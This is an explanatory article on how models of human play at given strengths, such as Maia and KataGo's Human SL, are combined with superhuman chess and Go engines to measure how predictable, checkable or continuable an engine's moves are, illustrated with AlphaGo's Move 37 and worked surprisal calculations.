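# Using models of human play to judge whether superhuman moves can be followed

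## Moves that no human would expect, and what it means to follow them

Chess and Go programs, known as engines, are now far stronger than any human and sometimes choose moves that expert players would not have considered. Other programs learn from records of human games to predict what a player of a given strength would do. Researchers can use the two together to identify engine moves that such a player would not have found, help explain those moves, and measure how much strength an engine loses if it is limited to moves the player can follow. Board games suit this work because every game has a clear result and millions of human games are on record. The question of whether people can follow a more capable system's choices also arises wherever they have to judge its work, including the work of AI assistants.

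### Moves 37 and 78

The best-known unexpected move comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge. Players were used to seeing shoulder hits nearer the edge. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took almost fifteen minutes to answer it. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

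After the match Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a later page on the project, repeats the number as the chance of the move "being used". Neither identifies the part of the program that produced the number, but the obvious candidate is AlphaGo's policy network. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action in a situation a probability. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Its policy network learned from about 28 million positions in games between strong players (6 to 9 dan) on KGS, an online Go server. On positions held back from training, the network's most likely move matched the human's 57.0% of the time, a share known as move-matching accuracy.

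So the odds describe strong players on one server, and Lee was not typical of them. Move-matching accuracy also tests only the moves the network rates most likely, so it does not show that the network can distinguish a 1 in 10,000 move from a 1 in 2,000 move. The famous number is best read as an order of magnitude.

AlphaGo played the move anyway because it used human habits to decide where to look first and its own evaluations to decide what to play. The program simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

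Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Here P(a) is the human-trained network's probability for the move, and N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it. Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached, which combines the output of a value network that predicts the winner from a position with the results of quick playouts to the end of the game. u(a) is a bonus for humanlike moves that shrinks as a move gets more visits. If a favourite has a probability of 30% and an untried move has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the favourite starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large. The two bonuses are equal once the favourite has had 2,999 visits, if the other move is still untried. From then on the evaluations matter more and more, and when the search ends AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*,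 infers that Move 37 must have had a very high action value, Q(a), to overcome such a low starting probability.

Hassabis calls move 37 decisive, because a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Analysis with stronger engines suggests that the move mattered less than that. David Wu, the main developer of the open-source Go engine KataGo, commented on *What was so great about Move 37*, a question on the forum LessWrong. He reported that KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over the move and the next few, and that both players had other options about equally good. The flat evaluation is weak evidence by itself, because an engine's estimate for a position already assumes a good next move, so playing that move should barely change it. The equally good alternatives are evidence against calling the move decisive. The move was still sound, since in the analysis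 published as AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would make one other exchange first and then play exactly the same move.

Two games later, in game four, Lee played move 78, which Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000. It led to his only win. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis wrote that the value network's output, AlphaGo's win probability (an engine's estimate of the chance of winning from a position), was about 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo had overrated its position for eight moves. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after move 78, so the move worked against AlphaGo but might fail against a stronger opponent. A low probability under a model of human play shows that a move is unexpected, but judging whether it is also good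 requires an engine.

### Measuring surprise

Probabilities this small are easier to handle as logarithms. The surprisal of an action is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and for Move 37

−log₂(1/10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits.

Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so if the true figure were 1 in 20,000, the surprisal would be 14.3 bits. The probabilities of successive moves multiply, so their surprisals can be added to give a total for a whole game. Silver and colleagues give about 250 legal moves for a typical Go position, so any one move chosen at random would have a surprisal of about 8 bits. The surprisal of move 37 was about five bits higher. On the stated odds, a strong human was about forty times less likely to play it than a player choosing at random, presumably because players had learned to avoid the shape.

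Surprisal depends on whose play the model predicts, so Move 37 can be very unlikely under one policy and an ordinary candidate under another. Wu found that a recent KataGo network, which learned mainly from games against itself, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, or 2 bits of surprisal.

The most important difference among human players is strength, which is expressed as a rating. The usual system, Elo, converts a rating gap d into the stronger player's expected share of the points, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 230-point gap gives 79%, the figure Silver and colleagues use, and they equate that gap with roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS. AlphaGo's policy network learned from a narrow band of players at the top of the scale, so its predictions don't show what would surprise a beginner. That requires a skill-matched predictor, a model trained on human games that gives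 the probability of each move for a player of a stated strength. The standard example is the Maia programs for chess, each trained on players of one level.

Surprisal is defined for single moves. To compare two players' habits as a whole, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is an average of extra surprisal. Suppose a position has only two sensible moves, A and B. A predictor for club players gives A a probability of 7/8 and B a probability of 1/8, while an engine's policy gives each of them 1/2. For an onlooker who expects club play, A has a surprisal of 0.19 bits and B has a surprisal of 3 bits. The engine plays them equally often, so this onlooker's average surprisal is 1.60 bits. An onlooker who knew the engine's policy exactly would still average 1 bit, since the choice is a coin toss. The difference, 0.60 bits, is the KL divergence of the engine's policy from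 the club player's. With q for the engine and p for the club player, the formula is the sum over moves of q(a) log₂(q(a)/p(a)).

The divergence changes if the two policies swap roles. When the club player moves and the onlooker expects the engine's policy, the same two policies give 0.46 bits. If the engine always plays B, its choice has no uncertainty, so the divergence is B's surprisal of 3 bits. Most engines in match play do settle on one move, so for them the divergence in a position equals the surprisal of the move they play.

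### Predictable, continuable, checkable

A player who did not expect a move can still follow it once it is played. "Legible", the general word for actions that a weaker party can follow, therefore covers at least three properties, and a move can have one without the others.

An action is predictable if the weaker party could have foreseen it. The clearest example in chess is a recapture. When one side takes a knight, almost anyone who knows the rules expects the other side to take the capturing piece. Surprisal under a predictor matched to the weaker party's skill measures predictability directly. Predictable moves aren't necessarily good, since beginners' blunders are predictable too.

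An action is checkable if the weaker party can verify that it is right. In a famous chess pattern, White gives up the queen next to the cornered black king. The king cannot take the queen because a knight guards it, so a rook has to, and the rook then fills the king's last free square. The knight then gives checkmate. Few beginners would think of giving up the queen, but any of them can confirm in a minute that each reply is forced. Move 37 could not be checked this way. Wu thinks its merit lies in an overall feeling for which positions to prefer, and doubts that anyone could usefully explain it in words. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed in 2026, also attributes the gap between humans and engines to this kind of judgement. In Lantz's *Go lives*, Morse argues that the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, calculates variations at least as well as KataGo, but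 cannot reliably say which of the positions at the end of two long variations is better. If Morse is right, the engine moves that are hard to check are mostly those that rest on judgement, and showing a strong player more variations will help only so far.

An action has the third property, being continuable, if the weaker party could carry on well after it. For example, a chess player might be able to simplify into either of two endings against a bare king, one with a rook and one with a bishop and a knight. An engine rates both as certain wins. Club players learn the rook ending early, but many of them would fail to win with the bishop and knight, because that ending takes up to 33 moves of exact play and the game is drawn if fifty moves pass without mate.

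An engine's win probability does not reflect this difference, because it is based on strong play from both sides afterwards. A match in July 2026 suggests how misleading this can be. Shin played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones already on the board. Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* put that starting position at 99% for Shin, who lost the first game and won the other two. Morse estimates that FineArt, another engine, wins about 90% of its online games against ordinary professionals with the same handicap, which leaves the professionals winning about 10%. Those are casual games at a minute per move, and the 99% may come from a different engine, but the gap between 99% and 10% is too large for these details to explain.

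Preparation can narrow the gap. In the second game, Shin steered into one of the longest and most treacherous known opening sequences. According to Morse, he played it without error, having memorised the answers from KataGo's analysis. A position's difficulty therefore depends on what the player already knows as well as on the board.

The same gap can make a strong move bad advice for a novice. Microsoft's *Project Maia* warns that suggesting an advanced move to a novice may be dangerous, because the novice may not understand the resulting position. Suppose the engine's best move has a 70% chance of winning if the player finds one difficult follow-up, and a 10% chance otherwise. A novice who finds it one time in four has a 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10% = 25% chance of winning. Now suppose a duller move is rated at 60%, and every natural continuation keeps the chance near 55%. That move is more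 than twice as good for this novice, although the engine would label it an inaccuracy.

### What a skill-matched predictor can do beside an engine

The simplest way to use the engine and the predictor together is to mark strong moves that a player would probably have missed. The engine estimates each move's win probability, and the predictor estimates the chance that a player of a given rating would choose it. A marked move scores high on the first and very low on the second. Neither program can do this alone, because the predictor rates Move 37 and a wild blunder as about equally unlikely, and the engine has no information about what people find hard.

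A predictor can also help explain a strange move. Someone who wonders about the move usually has another in mind, and the predictor can identify the most likely one. The explanation can then compare the two and show what goes wrong after the expected move. This works best when the expected move leads to a concrete problem. With a move like Move 37, where the alternatives were nearly as good, there may be little to show.

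The third use is measuring the legibility-performance trade-off, the performance given up to make actions easier for a weaker party to follow. A researcher can bar an engine from every move that the predictor rates below some probability, play it against the unrestricted version, and convert the score into a rating difference. If the restricted engine scores 21%, limiting it to predictable moves has lowered its rating by about 230 points. This measures the trade-off only for the first kind of legibility. A separate test is needed to show whether the weaker player can also carry on from the positions the restricted engine reaches, or check its choices.

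## Models that predict the moves of players at a given strength

Marking surprising moves, explaining them and limiting an engine to predictable ones all depend on the predictor's accuracy. Maia, the first predictor aimed at chess players of a chosen level, appeared in 2020, and later predictors use most of the same method.

### Training on human games

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia from games on Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was then 1525. They sorted the games into rating bins 100 points wide, from 1100 to 1900, and kept only games between players in the same bin. They left out the fastest games, which allow each player a minute or less, and any move made with under 30 seconds left, because players in a hurry may move almost at random. Each of the nine bins supplied 12 million games.

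A separate neural network then learned from each bin. The design came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move. Training adjusts the network slightly to raise the probability of the move the human played. Over millions of positions, this lowers the average surprisal of the human moves. The average is lowest when the network gives each move, including mistakes, the probability with which players of that level choose it, so a network cannot do well by always predicting the best move.

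Maia predicts moves without search, so it never plays out continuations from the position. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small search of ten continuations, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because search finds refutations that the human player overlooked. Some later programs use gentler forms of search that improve predictions slightly. Showing Maia's network the last six moves by each side raised accuracy by about 3 points.

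### Why a weakened engine is no substitute

Chess sites have long offered easier opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine looks. If this made engines err as people do, Maia would be unnecessary. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether it does, using 15 versions of Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, that looked between 1 and 15 half-moves ahead. They used nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for each rating bin.

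The Stockfish versions matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time. All of them, including the weak versions, predicted strong players better than weak players. At almost every player level, a version with a deep search predicted best, although it played far better than the people it was predicting. The version that looked one half-move ahead even predicted people better than the one that looked five ahead. Limiting the search makes Stockfish easier to beat, but doesn't lead it to make the same mistakes as people.

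Another way to weaken Leela is to stop its training early. The best of eight versions reached a 46% match with human moves. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, agrees with the many players who had found Leela more humanlike than Stockfish. However, none of the eight versions was specific to a skill level. One of them matched 40% of players' moves at each of the ratings 1100, 1500 and 1900.

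Every Maia network predicted the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900 more accurately than any version of Stockfish or Leela did. The lowest Maia score, for the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, equalled Leela's best score. Each network was most accurate near the rating level it was trained on. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8% on players rated 1200, and the 1900 network at 52.9% on players rated 1900. Most networks peaked one rating bin above the one they were trained on, perhaps because stronger players are more consistent and therefore easier to predict.

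Any two of the nine networks still gave the same most likely move in 65% to 79% of positions. The rating therefore changes the prediction in a minority of positions, and most of what Maia learned applies to club players in general.

### From Maia to Maia-3

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. This allowed training on games between unequal players, which Maia had excluded. Changing the player's own rating alters Maia-2's top prediction in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating alters it in up to 6%.

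Allie (2025) is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It treats a game as a text whose words are moves, and it predicts the next move from the whole game so far. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which is also a transformer but takes the board as its input, with each of the 64 squares as a unit. Maia-3 learns which squares are relevant to each other, given the pieces present and how they move.

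Monroe and colleagues compare all four on a test set originally made for Allie. It contains 884,049 positions from 2022 Lichess blitz games (3 to 8 minutes per player), excluding opening moves and moves made in time trouble.

| Predictor | Year | How it works | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | nine networks; the one nearest the player's rating makes the prediction | 51.6% |
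| Maia-2 | 2024 | one network, given both ratings and the current position | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2025 | one network, given the ratings and the whole game, plus search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | one network, given both ratings and the last eight positions | 57.1% |

Allie scores 55.7% without its search, so the search accounts for very little of its lead over Maia-2. Access to the earlier moves probably accounts for more. Tang and colleagues left these out of Maia-2 because they believed earlier moves hardly affect a player's choice. Monroe and colleagues tested this on a small version of Maia-3, which scored 54.0% from the current position alone and 55.4% with the seven positions before it. Including 31 earlier positions gave no further improvement. The gain was largest for weak players, whose earlier moves may reveal a plan or a weakness. Even GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI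 that also had the record of the game, scored 53.7% on this test, ahead of Maia-2.

The step from Maia to Maia-2 looks larger in Tang and colleagues' own results, where Maia-2 leads the best single Maia network by almost 2 points. Choosing the best Maia network for each of their three rating groups shrinks the lead to 0.8 points.

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, independently compared Maia, Maia-2 and Allie (without search) on four sets of human games. The models ranked in the same order on every set, with Allie 3 to 5 points ahead of Maia-2. Their own model, UniMaia, lets a user describe the player's strength and the opening in a sentence, which a language model converts into adjustments to a Leela network. UniMaia came between Maia-2 and Allie on the three sets where they tested it, so users give up a little accuracy for the convenience of text instructions.

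No predictor can reach 100%, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, and so does the same person on different days. If eight players in ten choose one move and two choose another, the best possible prediction is right 80% of the time. This limit also varies with strength. Monroe and colleagues think that weak players' moves are simple to model but erratic, so accuracy for them levels off at around 50% however large the network is. Strong players are more consistent but have subtler reasons for their moves, and larger networks still improve accuracy for them. For very strong players, Maia-3 is up to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier model without search. Nobody has measured the limit, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 43% a better model could predict.

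### Consistency from one rating to the next

Estimating the rating at which players start to find a move requires predictions that change consistently as the rating rises. Maia's nine networks were trained independently, so their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating to the next. For example, they might predict that players rated 1300 find a move, players rated 1400 blunder, and players rated 1500 find the move again.

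Tang and colleagues therefore tested what they call coherence. They took about 100,000 positions for which Stockfish had identified the correct move, raised the rating one level at a time, and checked whether the predicted probability of that move rose each time. It did in 1% of positions for Maia and 27% for Maia-2. They also counted the positions in which the top prediction changed only once, from a wrong move to the correct one. The models were much closer on this measure, with about 17% for Maia and 22% for Maia-2.

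The first test is strict, since even a tiny dip anywhere in the range counts as a failure. Some positions ought to fail it, such as those where beginners make the right capture automatically but intermediate players think longer and decide against it. Tang and colleagues chose not to force the model to be coherent for this kind of reason. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the model is realistic, because the predictions of a single network with the rating as an input tend to vary smoothly whether or not real players improve that way. To check whether they do, researchers would have to follow the same people as their ratings rise.

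UniMaia's probabilities also shift fairly smoothly with the rating in its instructions. But Siu and Istead found that for ratings far below those in its training games, it partly reverts to stronger play, probably because of the engine network it is built on. A predictor's output for a complete beginner may therefore describe a stronger player.

### Go players by rank and period

Go amateurs have ranks instead of ratings. Kyu ranks run from about 20, near beginner level, down to 1, and dan ranks continue from 1 up to 9. In July 2024 the KataGo project released Human SL (for "supervised learning"), a network that takes the players' ranks and the date of the game as inputs. The date matters because opening fashions changed after AlphaZero. A user can set these inputs to a 5-kyu amateur from before or after that change, or to a professional from any year between 1800 and 2023.

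KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the notes for that release, illustrates the effect of rank with an early version of the network. The network predicts that a 20-kyu player will just follow the opponent's stones. At 1 dan it favours moves that make good local shape, and at 9 dan its first choice is a precise weak point that engine analysis confirms as one of the best moves. The notes warn that because the network does not search, its predictions most resemble a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading is the Go term for calculating ahead). They will therefore be less accurate for high dan players, who read well.

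Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested the network on 1,000 games per rank from the Fox Go server. Its accuracy rose from 40% at 16 kyu to 56% at 9 dan. This rise can still fit the warning if strong players are more consistent, because the highest possible accuracy then also rises with rank, and the network can fall further short of it. Their results for professionals support this reading. On games from 2022, Human SL alone matched 56.6% of moves. Blending its output with that of a KataGo network trained by self-play raised this to 58.6%, so Human SL had missed some moves that knowledge of good play could predict.

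Human SL also underestimates how often weak players reply close to the opponent's last stone. To compensate, Hsueh and Ikeda raised the probabilities of nearby moves, which increased accuracy by 6.8 points at 16 kyu and 1.5 points at 9 dan. In one position, a 1-kyu player replied right next to the last stone. Human SL had given that reply a probability of 7.7%, and had given 72% to a move elsewhere that broke through the opponent's stones. The correction raised the reply's probability to 41% and lowered its surprisal from 3.7 bits to 1.3, so most of the apparent surprise came from an error in the predictor.

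### Predicting moves and playing at the right strength

Accuracy depends only on which move a model ranks first. Suppose again that eight players in ten choose one move and two choose another. Hsueh and Ikeda compare a model that gives the two moves 80% and 20% with one that gives them 60% and 40%. Both are right 80% of the time, but only the first has the correct probabilities. Their average surprisal differs, at 0.72 bits for the first model and 0.85 bits for the second.

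Tang and colleagues report this measure as perplexity. An average surprisal of 2 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 4, as if the player were choosing at random among four moves. Maia-2's perplexity is 4.07 (about 2.0 bits), compared with 4.67 (about 2.2 bits) for the best Maia network. Such averages reveal little about how well a model predicts the rarest moves. A predictor is calibrated if players choose the moves it rates at 1% about 1% of the time, but it can have a good average without being calibrated. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found a related weakness when they used Maia to predict whether a player was about to blunder, meaning to lose at least 10 points of win probability. A network trained only for that task did far better, with up to 71.7% of its predictions correct on a test set in which half the moves were blunders.

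The difference between predicting moves and assigning them the right probabilities matters most when a model plays whole games. Hsueh and Ikeda tested Human SL, set to its opponent's rank, against three older Go programs of known strength. When it always played its most likely move, it was much too strong, winning 82.5%, 97.5% and 96% of its games. When it picked moves at random according to its probabilities, it was too weak, winning 28%, 38.5% and 24.5%.

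Always playing the most likely move works like a majority vote. If six players in ten find a winning move and four choose a losing one, a model that plays this way wins every time, while the average player wins only 60% of the time. Picking moves at random according to their predicted probabilities would reproduce the average player exactly if the probabilities were perfect, but they aren't, and one terrible move can lose a long game. As a compromise, Hsueh and Ikeda raised each probability to a power and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Powers between 1.05 and 1.2, used together with the correction for nearby moves, brought the win rates close to 50%. The best power varied with rank in no clear pattern, so it has to be tuned for each setting.

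*Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Buffett, 2026) gives a similar example from chess. A model that puts 95% of its probability on the right move and 5% on strange blunders would predict moves very well, but it would blunder about twice in a 40-move game. In October 2026, Buffett compared three current models: Maia-3, Allie 2.0 (a new version about 16 times the size of the first) and Buffett's own Chessbook-1, which plays the training games on the site Chessbook.

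On 28,000 positions from blitz games played in September 2026, Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of the players' moves, and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each matched 57.3%. Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched only 24% to 40%. Buffett scores Chessbook-1 much higher than the other two for playing at the intended strength, at 81 out of 100 compared with 56 for Maia-3 and 48 for Allie 2.0. According to Buffett, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, and Allie 2.0 strays from its target strength at both the lowest and highest ratings.

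The accuracy results are more trustworthy than the strength scores because they come from games played after the training data of all three models ended, and they don't favor Buffett's own model. The strength scores use Buffett's own scale and put Buffett's model well ahead, so they need independent confirmation. The more general finding that equally accurate predictors can play at quite different strengths is consistent with what Hsueh and Ikeda saw in Go.

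### Strong players, slow games and individuals

Predictors match the moves of very strong players most often. In Buffett's blitz test, Maia-3 matched 48.1% of the moves of players rated 600 to 1000 and 62.6% for those rated above 2600. But predictors probably also fall furthest short of what is possible with very strong players, and there is little data on them. Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 into a single group, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the very best players remain difficult to model. Allie's test set has only 205 positions from games rated above 2850, so the margin of error there is more than 7 points. Monroe and colleagues added more games at both extremes and found that Maia-3's accuracy stops rising above about 2600. They do not know whether the best players are less predictable or whether the model fails to capture something about their play.

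Long thinking times cause a related problem, because a network without search produces its prediction in one step, while a player with half an hour can examine and reject a first idea. The training games are also mostly quick. Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games, and its inputs include neither the time left on the clock nor the time a player has spent on a move. Chessbook-1 and Allie 2.0 do take the clock into account.

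Siu and Istead warn that models trained on Lichess may not carry over well to tournament games at a physical board or to correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move. In their own test, Allie matched 55.7% of moves in tournament games and 53.9% in a comparable set of online games. But tournament players are probably stronger on average, and therefore more predictable, which could hide a loss of accuracy from the slower pace. A fair comparison would need players of equal strength at different speeds.

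A predictor given only a player's rating captures almost none of that player's individual style. Its prediction for "a player rated 1500" is an average over many people with different openings, habits and blind spots. Monroe and colleagues recount that these habits are distinctive enough for researchers in 2021 to have reliably identified chess players from a few of their games. A year later, the same group trained a Maia network further on one player's games, which improved its predictions of that player's moves. This approach needs many games per player. Maia4All, a 2025 system, needs far fewer because it starts from a set of prototype players and adapts from there.

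## Turning predictions into a measure of how hard a move is to follow

A researcher can calculate at least four scores for a single move from a predictor's probabilities and an engine's win probabilities. An invented chess position with a 1500-rated player to move shows how they differ. The engine's best move, A, wins 70% of the time, but the predictor gives the player a 0.02 probability of choosing it. Move B wins 66% of the time and has a probability of 0.50. The other moves share the remaining 0.48 and win 60% of the time on average.

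| Score (invented figures) | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal for a player rated 1500 | 5.6 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Lowest rating at which it is the likeliest move | 1900 | 1200 |
| Gain over the player's probable moves | 6.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Chance of winning if the player must continue | 52% | 60% |

### Four scores for one move

Surprisal measures how unlikely the player was to choose the move. It depends partly on the number of reasonable alternatives. If ten moves are equally attractive, each has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, although none would puzzle anyone. Subtracting the surprisal of the most likely move corrects for this. Those ten moves then all score zero, while move A still scores 4.6 bits.

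The lowest rating at which a move becomes the most likely choice measures its difficulty on a scale that players already know. A researcher can find it by keeping the position fixed and raising the rating given to the predictor. *Playing Dumb* (2026) does this to study how Maia-2 simulates different levels, changing both players' ratings together across the model's 11 rating categories. These run from below 1100 to 2000 or above, so the score is accurate only to about 100 points. Siu and Istead explain that Maia-3 interpolates between ratings, which allows finer steps. Monroe and colleagues also gave all skill levels equal weight when training Maia-3, which should help at the lowest and highest ratings.

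The most likely move at a given rating may still be one that most players at that rating would not choose, and a move like Move 37 may not be the most likely at any rating. Maia-2's top prediction often changes more than once as the rating rises, so it is safer to score a move by the lowest rating from which it stays the top prediction. The score also treats skill as a single scale. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that more precise models may reveal new differences among players with the same rating, in which case two players rated 1500 could find different moves hard.

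The third score is the win probability that a move gains over the player's probable choices. With V(a) for the engine's win probability after move *a*, and p(b) for the chance that the player chooses move *b*, the gain is

V(a) − Σ p(b) V(b).

In the example, the player's own choice is worth 0.02 × 70 + 0.50 × 66 + 0.48 × 60 = 63.2% on average, so A gains 6.8 points and B gains 2.8. The gain separates surprising moves that are worth studying from those that make little difference. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related measure, win probability loss, the drop in a strong engine's estimate after a move. On that scale, A loses nothing, and the player's own choice loses 6.8 points on average.

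The last score is the player's expected result if they have to continue from the new position. Hamade and colleagues define interpretability this way, calling a strong agent's action interpretable if and only if a weaker agent can find an effective follow-up. Suppose that only the next move is difficult. After A, the player finds the right follow-up 40% of the time and keeps the 70% chance, but otherwise drops to 40%, for an average of 52%. After B, the player finds a good follow-up 75% of the time and keeps 66%, but otherwise drops to 42%, for an average of 60%.

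To estimate this score in a real position, a researcher can play out many games with the predictor choosing the player's moves. The researcher has to fix the opponent's strength in advance, since a position that a 1500-rated player would win against an equal may be hopeless against an engine. A quicker method uses a second output of Maia-2, which Tang and colleagues trained to predict the result of the game. Both methods are less reliable in positions that human games seldom reach, and an engine's moves often lead to such positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested Maia for this problem in games where its moves alternated at random with those of the engine Leela. Maia still showed most of the human biases examined, including a tendency to capture and give check, but this does not show that its predictions were as accurate as usual.

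### The price of a more predictable move

An engine can take predictability into account by playing the move with the highest value of

V(a) − λ × surprisal(a).

Here λ is how many points of win probability the engine will give up to make its move one bit less surprising, which means twice as likely. Move A scores 70 − 5.64λ and move B scores 66 − λ. The scores are equal when λ = 4 / 4.64, or about 0.86 points per bit. The engine plays A when λ is below that value and B when it is above.

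The switching point depends on how accurate the predictor is for rare moves, which is where its accuracy is hardest to check. If the true probability of A were 0.04 instead of 0.02, A's surprisal would be one bit lower and the engine would not switch until λ reached 1.10.

Raising λ and averaging the results over many positions traces out a trade-off curve. Suppose there are two more invented positions. In one, the predictable move scores 1 point lower and saves 3 bits, so the engine switches to it at λ = 0.33. In the other, the predictable move scores 12 points lower and saves 4 bits, so the engine doesn't switch until λ = 3. The averages over all three positions are as follows.

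| λ (points per bit) | Predictable moves played | Average win probability lost | Average surprisal saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | 0 of 3 | 0 points | 0 bits |
| 0.33 to 0.86 | 1 of 3 | 0.3 points | 1.0 bits |
| 0.86 to 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.7 points | 2.5 bits |
| above 3 | 3 of 3 | 5.7 points | 3.9 bits |

The curve gets steeper because the engine first makes the changes that lose the fewest points per bit removed. Removing the first bit loses a third of a point, while removing the last 1.3 bits loses 4 points. At λ = 0 the engine plays at full strength, and at a very high λ it plays the human's most likely move, even when it is a mistake.

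A fixed penalty per bit of surprisal can miss a sensible compromise. Suppose the original position also has a move C that wins 67% of the time and has a probability of 0.10, or 3.3 bits. C lies between A and B on both measures, but it scores higher than B only when λ is below 0.43 and higher than A only when λ is above 1.29, so the engine never plays it. If the engine instead caps surprisal, playing the best move under 4 bits, it will choose C.

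Neither λ nor a cap has a natural value, but the continuation score can sometimes supply one. If the player will have to take over and finish the game with probability t, A is worth 70 − 18t and B is worth 66 − 6t, so B is better once t exceeds one third. The choice then depends on the probability of a handover, which people can estimate, rather than on how much one bit of surprise is worth.

### Whether improbable means incomprehensible

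A low predicted probability shows only that players seldom play a move, and they may still be able to follow it easily. Some players may never have looked at the move and would need only to be shown it. Others may have considered and rejected it, so they would need an argument for it. The predictor does not distinguish between these two groups.

Moves that players overlook are often obvious once someone points them out. *Modeling the Centaur* draws on earlier research into "invisible moves", good moves that people miss because of biases such as a habit of following chess-club rules like castling early, or a reluctance to move pieces backwards. A knight retreat that traps the enemy queen may therefore have a high surprisal, yet a beginner will understand it as soon as it is played. Maia reproduced the club habits but retreated as readily as Leela did, so it may underestimate how surprising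 people find retreats.

The best answer is to compare the engine's win probability with the continuation score. After the knight retreat, the player only has to capture the queen, so the two figures should be almost equal. After move A, they differ by 18 points. A large gap combined with high surprisal is much better evidence that a move is hard to follow than high surprisal alone. But a player might continue well without understanding why the move was good.

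The inference can also fail in the other direction, when players choose a good move for the wrong reason. Suppose half of the players at some level bring out a knight because they learned to develop their pieces early, but the move is good only because it prepares a sacrifice that one in twenty of them would find. The knight move has a surprisal of just 1 bit, although most of the players who choose it don't see why it is good.

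Scoring the whole plan reveals much of this difficulty. The chance that a player finds both the knight move and the sacrifice is 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is 5.3 bits, almost as surprising as move A. This method works when the reason for a move shows up in later moves, but it cannot detect when a player finds the entire sequence by habit or luck. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask players what they were thinking.

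The hardest objection to answer is that a move can be much easier to check than to find, as with the queen sacrifice that forces mate. None of the four scores measures how easy a move is to check. The continuation score comes closest, but it tests whether the player can continue without help, not whether they could verify a line someone else supplies.

Hamade and colleagues argue that a chess move may have no short explanation. They note that computer scientists believe the general problem of evaluating game trees lies outside NP, the class of problems in which a correct "yes" has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. A proof that a move wins must include an answer to each of the opponent's replies, and then to each reply that follows, so it can grow exponentially with the length of the line. Forced mates avoid this growth because the opponent has hardly any choices, but quiet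 moves that slightly improve a position usually do not.

This reply is sound but limited. The complexity argument concerns the hardest cases as games grow larger, so it cannot rule out a short proof for a particular move on an ordinary board. People also accept much less than a proof. Two or three convincing lines may satisfy a strong player, perhaps wrongly. For tactical moves, an engine could count the positions in the smallest tree of replies that proves its choice, which would give a rough fifth score. For moves that rest on judgement, only testing people can show how easy they are to check.

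### Robots that show where they are going

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two of these properties before chess researchers took them up. They use "legible" in a narrow sense, for motion that lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. They showed that motion can be predictable without making the robot's goal clear.

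When a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together, a straight reach is the most predictable movement, but for most of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. Swinging the hand out to the right makes the goal clear sooner, but nobody who knew the goal would have expected the detour.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define predictability and legibility using a cost C, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. They define the predictability of a path as exp(−C), so C is minus the logarithm of predictability and corresponds to surprisal in chess. To score legibility, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability an observer would assign to the robot's true goal at each moment, then average these probabilities with more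 weight on the early moments. The observer assigns a goal more probability when the path so far lies on a route to it with a low C.

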